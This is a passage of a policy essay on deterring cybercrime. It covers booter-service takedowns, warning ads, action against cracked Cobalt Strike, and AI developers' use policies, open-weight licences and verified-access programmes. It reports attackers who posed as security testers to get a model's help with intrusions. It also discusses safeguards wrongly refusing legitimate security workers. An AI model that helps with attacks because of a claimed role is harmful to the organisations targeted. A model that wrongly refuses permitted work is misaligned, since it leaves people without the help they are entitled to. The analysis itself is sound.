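Collier and colleagues compared the trends in attacks on British and American targets. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. The advertising campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and while it ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. British attacks stayed level until August, two months after the campaign ended, and then began to grow again.

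This result does not fit the idea that rules on users fail while rules on infrastructure work. The attacks had been illegal in Britain for years, and the advertisements added no penalty or technical barrier. They changed only what searchers knew about the law, and perhaps how likely they thought the police were to notice them.

The customers were probably unusually easy to influence. Most are young and lose interest after buying a few attacks, so booters constantly need new customers. Many believed that booting was legal or too trivial for the police to care about. Few took the precautions that a committed criminal would. When Vu and colleagues logged visits to the seized sites, only about 2 per cent came through a public proxy or VPN, and none through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

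The timing probably mattered too. A 17-year-old who has just lost a game may not know that booting is illegal, but the advertisement reached him as he looked for a way to take revenge. An NCA officer told Collier and colleagues that the police could be present "at the first point that criminal intent is shown". In terms of Becker's model, the campaign raised customers' perceived chance of punishment, even if the real chance barely changed.

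Later campaigns have not clearly repeated the success. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven that ran in 2021 and 2022 in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used the same Cambridge records and compared each country with similar ones that had no campaign:

- Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect.
- Attacks on Portugal fell by 36 per cent, although the weekly estimates were erratic.
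- Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 30 per cent during its second campaign.

These comparisons are imprecise because each involved only a few countries and the number of attacks swings widely from week to week. An estimated 27 per cent fall in Denmark was not statistically significant. Google also cut the Norwegian campaign short, saying it had broken advertising rules.

Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest several reasons for the difference. During the British campaign, the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home and running workshops for them, so the advertisements may account for only part of the effect. The British messages all stressed the law, while some of the later ones appealed to social disapproval by saying that attacks ruin games for everyone. The last round of advertisements also covered hacking in general. The British finding may also be less solid than it looked, since it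 rests on one country, one period and a comparison with the United States. Advertising the law is cheap enough to be worth trying, but the evidence that it works is much weaker than the original study suggested.

The NCA went further in 2022 by setting up fake booters. People who registered saw a warning instead of an attack, and officers visited a few at home. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after about a week. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers, argues that their larger purpose was to make customers wonder whether the next booter belonged to the police. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest and fewer claims that booting was legal than five years earlier.

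### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate what an intruder would do after getting into a company's network. Its software on the infected computer carries out commands sent from a server the tester controls. Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls.

Criminals avoid these checks by using stolen older versions that have been "cracked", or altered to run without a valid licence. Attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service in 2021. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft also says hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million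 devices in two years.

Fortra's checks on buyers are an infrastructure rule that the company set itself, and they only work while Fortra controls the copies. They may still keep current versions away from criminals, but anyone who has a leaked old version can use it without Fortra's approval.

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations permission to disrupt the criminals' servers. The companies relied partly on copyright, because the cracked copies contained their code. They could therefore act without knowing who the criminals were. With the order, they notified internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which helped take the servers offline and cut the attackers off from the computers they had infected. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and said this would not be a one-time action.

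The National Crime Agency led a similar operation between 24 and 28 June 2024. Police and companies notified 129 internet providers in 27 countries of 690 IP addresses running unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, and 593 of those addresses, or 86 per cent, were offline by the end of the week, according to the agency. Europol said such actions would continue as long as criminals kept abusing old versions, ITPro reported in *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*.

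Fortra's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing Cobalt Strike*, published almost two years after the court order, says that unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. It also reports that more than 200 domain names were seized. If the 80 per cent figure is right, this is a much larger and longer effect than any booter takedown achieved. But Fortra does not give the starting number or explain how it counted, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control. Criminals may also have become better at hiding their servers from scans.

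Fewer pirated copies may not mean fewer attacks. Criminals can switch to similar programs such as Sliver, which is free and open source, so no seller vets its users and its copies can't be pirated. Fortra doesn't report how many attackers switched. A better test would be to compare the number of intrusions using any such tool before and after March 2023, which would show whether switching cancelled much of the benefit.

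Unlike a ban on possession, these actions cost licensed testers little, because police and companies go after only the unauthorised copies.

### What had to be repeated

| Action | How long the effect lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | 13 weeks | No forum of similar size replaced it |
| FBI seizures, December 2018 | 10 weeks | Much larger seizures four years later |
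| Seizures, December 2022 | About 6 weeks at most | More seizures in May 2023, and of 27 booters in December 2024 |
| British search advertisements | About 8 months, including 2 after they ended | Growth resumed |
| Action against cracked Cobalt Strike | At least two years, by Fortra's count | Continuous takedown notices |

Booter seizures came months or years apart, but operators needed only a day or two to return. Fortra and its partners send notices continuously and have automated part of the work. After they detect a cracked copy, it now stays online for less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Continuous enforcement may explain much of the difference in results. It may also matter for phone companies that carry scam calls, because new carriers replace those the FCC removes. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns could be most useful during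 school holidays and at Christmas, when police expect more attacks.

Police are now combining seizures with direct warnings on a larger scale. According to 2026 press headlines listed by the security company Aviatrix, officials seized 53 more booter domains and European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop launching attacks. Police could test whether a warning alone changes behavior by sending the next batch of emails to a random half of a list of known customers and waiting before contacting the rest.

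## Use policies, licences and identity checks for AI models

Fortra can vet the people who buy Cobalt Strike, but it loses control of a copy once someone cracks it. AI developers face a similar difference between the models they run on their own computers and the models they let people download. Their rules for users can read almost identically in both cases, typically forbidding fraud, hacking and sexual abuse, but the developer's power to enforce them differs:

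| Arrangement | Who can see a breach | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which customers reach over the internet | The developer, whose computers process every request | Refuse the request, close the account or tell the police |
| Open-weight model, which anyone can download | Usually nobody but the user | Sue, or ask websites to delete their copies |
| Gated access, where only verified customers get the strongest abilities | The developer, which also knows who the customer is | Close the account and make it harder for the customer to return |

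### Closing accounts

The use policy of a hosted model is a use restriction, but the developer can enforce it through the servers that run the model. For example, xAI could stop Grok from producing most of the fake images of undressed people because it ran the model itself.

Developers also publish accounts of the misuse they find. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models for routine work such as translation, research and finding errors in code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had posed as security testers. Anthropic closed their accounts over about ten days as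 it identified them, and warned affected organisations.

In these cases the developers found determined offenders without needing their cooperation, which American authorities could rarely do with robocallers abroad. But the reports do not show how much misuse the developers missed. Companies choose which cases to publish, and in every published case the offender used the model for a while before anyone noticed.

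Closing an account is a weak penalty if the offender can open another. Suppose that misuse earns g a day, that the developer takes t days to notice and close an account, and that a replacement costs k. Misuse pays as long as:

g × t > k

Suppose a scammer earns $50 a day with a chatbot, and each account costs him $20 and lasts ten days before the developer catches him. He makes a profit of $480 per account. If the developer caught him within a day, he would still make $30. If detection still took ten days but an identity check raised the cost of an account to $300, because he had to buy a stolen identity, he would make $200. With both faster detection and the identity check, he would lose $250 per account. An identity check is therefore much more useful at a company that detects misuse quickly.

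The scammer gains from a hosted model only what he earns beyond what he could earn with his next best tool. If a downloadable model is almost as good, he will give up on the hosted one sooner, and his victims will be no better off. Determined users can also get around the safeguards on both hosted and downloaded models.

### Licences for models that anyone can run

Developers of open-weight models often attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but with almost no enforcement. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Outsiders learned of it because the researchers published papers about their work, which a fraudster would not do.

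*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) explains that once a model's files are widely available, its developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3 when it released the model's weights. A bank's lawyers would read that licence before the bank used the model, but an extortion gang would not, so any burden from the terms falls mostly on companies that meant no harm.

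A licence could still give a developer grounds to act against others. Microsoft and Fortra relied partly on copyright to get criminals' servers taken offline, and an AI developer could try the same against a website that offers a version of its model altered for crime. This would not affect copies people had already downloaded, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers a model's trained parameters.

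### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control before release. Moonshot used it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to Baptista, it removed cyber-related data from the text the model learned from and from the exercises used to train it further, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

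| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point improvement that the version without cuts had made on Kimi K3. General coding skill probably explains much of the remainder, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already has much of the knowledge needed to break it. Deeper cuts would presumably have made the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what most customers want it for.

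Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its model scored lower than DeepSeek's on this test, but would have scored higher without the cuts. An attacker who wants the stronger model can download DeepSeek's, so the cuts probably prevented little harm on their own. They would matter more if other developers of open models made similar cuts.

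The cuts apply to everyone who downloads the model, including defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially older systems that get little attention. A hospital checking such a system loses the same ability as a thief, although at 81 per cent the loss is small for both.

### How far open models trail

Restricting hosted models would deny criminals a great deal if open models were years behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a July test by the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies, in which Kimi K3, an open model, completed 17 of the 32 steps of a test attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide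 margin*, so its safeguards did not make up for its weights being public.

The gap narrowed quickly. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws, but the share of exploit tasks its open models could solve rose from a third to four-fifths in about three months.

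In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also calls it unlikely that frontier cyber ability will stay concentrated in a few American labs for long. On this view, restricting access gives defenders some months to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That time can be valuable if software makers use it, but any assessment of restrictions on hosted models has to consider that criminals can turn to other models.

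### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer cannot tell from a request for a working exploit whether the person has permission to attack the system. It can refuse everyone, help everyone or find out who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic now find out who is asking before they give access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. The same problem arises in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions. OpenAI announced a special access programme for vetted life scientists alongside GPT-5 in August 2025.

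OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. In April the company added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The current version, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red, which reduce refusals for approved users.

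Anthropic launched its programme in April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
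| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Developers still restrict what verified users can do. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Programme members must also let it retain their data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Developers can already monitor the use of hosted models, and approval links that use to a known identity.

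The programmes also have to protect approved accounts, because a thief who takes over a penetration tester's account gets the tester's access. From 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme needed a hardware-backed passkey or returned to default access, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. This kind of passkey is stored on a physical device that the user needs to log in. The identity check connects a real person to the account once, while the passkey protects the account at each later login, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

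These arrangements would have made the deception in Anthropic's 2025 case harder, because an attacker could no longer get the strongest abilities just by claiming to be a tester. A state with money and patience could still set up a plausible security company or recruit someone who works at one. Neither programme has run long enough, or been studied closely enough, to show whether fewer attacks followed.

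### What security workers put up with

The most common drawback for users is probably a refused request. The security website AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked one morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. The researcher lost a few hours but seems to have been content with the outcome. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* is more critical. It compares Anthropic's approval programme to a bank's checks on risky customers and finds it unclear whether the purpose is safety or protecting Anthropic from liability for damage.

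Anthropic warns on its help page that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work. In a letter to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting such mistakes. Users of OpenAI's programme are also mistakenly blocked, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* includes advice on unexpected safety messages. These documented cases and admissions do not show how often security workers are wrongly refused.

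What verification demands depends on who is applying. An individual who wants Defense Access from Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A large company's internal attack team needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and evidence of the team's own skill. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must show all of the following:

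- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A self-employed penetration tester therefore cannot qualify for Red Team Access on her own, however skilled she is. She can get Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real but not writing attack tools. A new two-person firm has to wait until it has been registered for a year. Testing firms also need separate approval before they use Claude for client work, which is most of what they do. Anthropic says this approval takes about a week.

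Everyday precautions take time too. Applicants for Defense Access must replace the digital keys that connect their programs to Claude at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme will stop accepting long-lived keys. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that OpenAI's hardware requirement prevents customers from fully automating some uses of its programme.

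These burdens fall on a fairly small group. Anthropic says nobody needs the programme to review code or fix known flaws. But, as with controls on hacking tools, a burden on security workers can also help criminals.

### Why the 2026 vulnerability figures do not show success

Researchers and software makers register publicly known security flaws in a shared numbered list. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the number registered in 2026 was more than double the 2025 figure, and that VulnCheck, a security company, says researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws by 13 November and that the share attackers had used stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

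The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed constant while the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. The constant share therefore doesn't show that restrictions on AI models kept criminals from using the new flaws. Cornelißen gives 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 so far. Garrity (2026) counted 495 for the first half of the year in VulnCheck's report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. If the two counts use the same method, attackers began using about 195 new flaws a month after June, up from about 83 a month before.

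The share of flaws that attackers exploit also depends on how many flaws defenders find. Suppose attackers exploit 1,000 of the 50,000 flaws recorded in one year, and 1,400 of the 100,000 recorded the next year, when AI helps researchers find more. The exploited share falls from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, while the number of exploited flaws rises by 40 per cent. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports similar real figures. Published flaws rose by 105 per cent from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent.

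The share began to decline before the access programmes started, so verified access did not cause the early decline. Garrity found that the share peaked at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* put it at 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI did not start its programme until February 2026.

Attackers also take time to use a flaw. Among the flaws they used, the median delay between publication and first known use was 80 days in the first half of 2026, so many of the flaws published in the autumn may still be added to the list. The median was 120 days in 2025, which suggests attackers are getting faster, though better detection could also explain the drop. Garrity says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the growth in recorded flaws.

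A count of flaws also doesn't measure how much damage each one does. Criminals can use one flaw against a single company or against 10,000. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found AI-discovered flaws more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, which is among the worst things a flaw can allow. If the share stayed the same but the flaws were worse, there would be more harm.

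Attackers had used only 14, or 1.3 per cent, of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for all flaws. These figures cannot separate the effect of restricting models from the effect of defenders finding more flaws. Researchers could learn more by asking, after each break-in, which AI tools the attacker had used, and by comparing attacks before and after the release of a strong open model such as K3.1 Pro.

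### How a weak duty on downstream firms can lower safety

So far the difficulty has been people who break rules. A rule can also fail when everyone it binds obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. The simplest version treats safety as a single number and goes in this order:

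1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and pays to bring it to safety level β₀.
4. The downstream firm pays to raise the product from β₀ to a final level β₁.
5. The product earns revenue of r for each unit of final safety, and the companies divide it.

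If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, the two profits are:

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the downstream firm, respectively. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds safety until another unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer adds δr/(2c₀) and the downstream firm adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁).

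The table applies these formulas to invented values. Each unit of safety earns 4, both cost factors are 1, and the companies split the revenue evenly. In the full game they would renegotiate the split after each change in the rules.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
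| 1.6 from the downstream firm only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 from the developer only | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 from the developer and 2.4 from the downstream firm | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the second row, the regulator requires a final safety level of 1.6, although the product would reach 2 without any rule. The developer now knows that the downstream firm must reach 1.6 whatever the developer does. If the developer spends nothing on safety, it saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.8 in revenue. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6, and the downstream firm pays for all of it. With these values, any required level between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A stricter duty on the downstream firm would not lower safety, but the firm would still pay most of the cost.

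The last row shows the other main result. When the regulator requires enough from both companies, safety rises and both earn more than without regulation. Each company wants the other to invest more, and the rule guarantees that it will. Laufer and colleagues show that, in the simple version of the game, regulation can backfire whenever the developer would have invested something in safety and the downstream firm would have made a profit.

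The game leaves out fraudsters and assumes that companies comply because the penalties are strict. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. That is plausible for a medical chatbot but less so for protection against misuse, which often harms someone other than the customer. If customers did not pay more for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce safety.

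The game is a reason for policies on AI users not to place every duty on those who deploy a model. If only the firms that build on open models were legally responsible, a developer such as Moonshot would have less reason to pay for filtering its training data. Placing duties on both developers and deployers avoids this, and the EU's AI Act has some duties for each.

### Should identity checks be mandatory?

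OpenAI and Anthropic run their programmes voluntarily. Someone who fails one company's check can try a developer that does not check, much as robocallers pick the carriers that vet their customers least. A law could require every provider of a model above some level of hacking or biological ability to verify its customers. Account closures would then be harder to evade, and the police would have records to use after an attack.

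Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could also check their customers. This could cover some users of open-weight models, because the strongest of these models are too big for most people to run at home. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, dozens of times the memory of an expensive gaming graphics card. An offender without a data centre would have to rent computers or use a company that hosts the model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. An offender could get around such a rule by using an American front company or a cloud company outside the US.

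The objections to mandatory checks are strongest when the checks cover everybody. If 100 million chatbot users each spent five minutes proving their identity, they would lose more than 8 million hours, or about 4,000 working years. Checking only 20,000 security workers, at two hours each, would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. Checking everybody would also raise the same privacy concerns as the FCC's proposed checks on phone customers. Most misuse of ordinary chatbots, such as writing a convincing scam email, doesn't need an especially capable model, so offenders would move to a free downloadable one that runs on a laptop.

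A check limited to dangerous abilities avoids most of this, but it gives whoever sets the conditions power over who may do security work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a foreign electricity company that wants that tier has to accept American involvement in the decision. OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on what it considers high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A mandatory rule could help by giving rejected applicants a right of appeal, which a company's own programme need not offer. It could also make things worse by making one company's paperwork a legal requirement, which could shut out self-employed researchers everywhere at once.

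The strongest argument against a mandatory rule is that its benefit may not last. Governments can check the customers of companies within their reach, but open models keep improving, and developers keep fitting more ability into smaller ones. In October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools that find flaws. Baptista reports that the draft was still open for public comment. If both countries limited what their developers release, offenders would have fewer substitutes and identity checks would be more effective. If only one did, offenders would download the other's models, and identity checks would apply only when they had to rent computers to run them.
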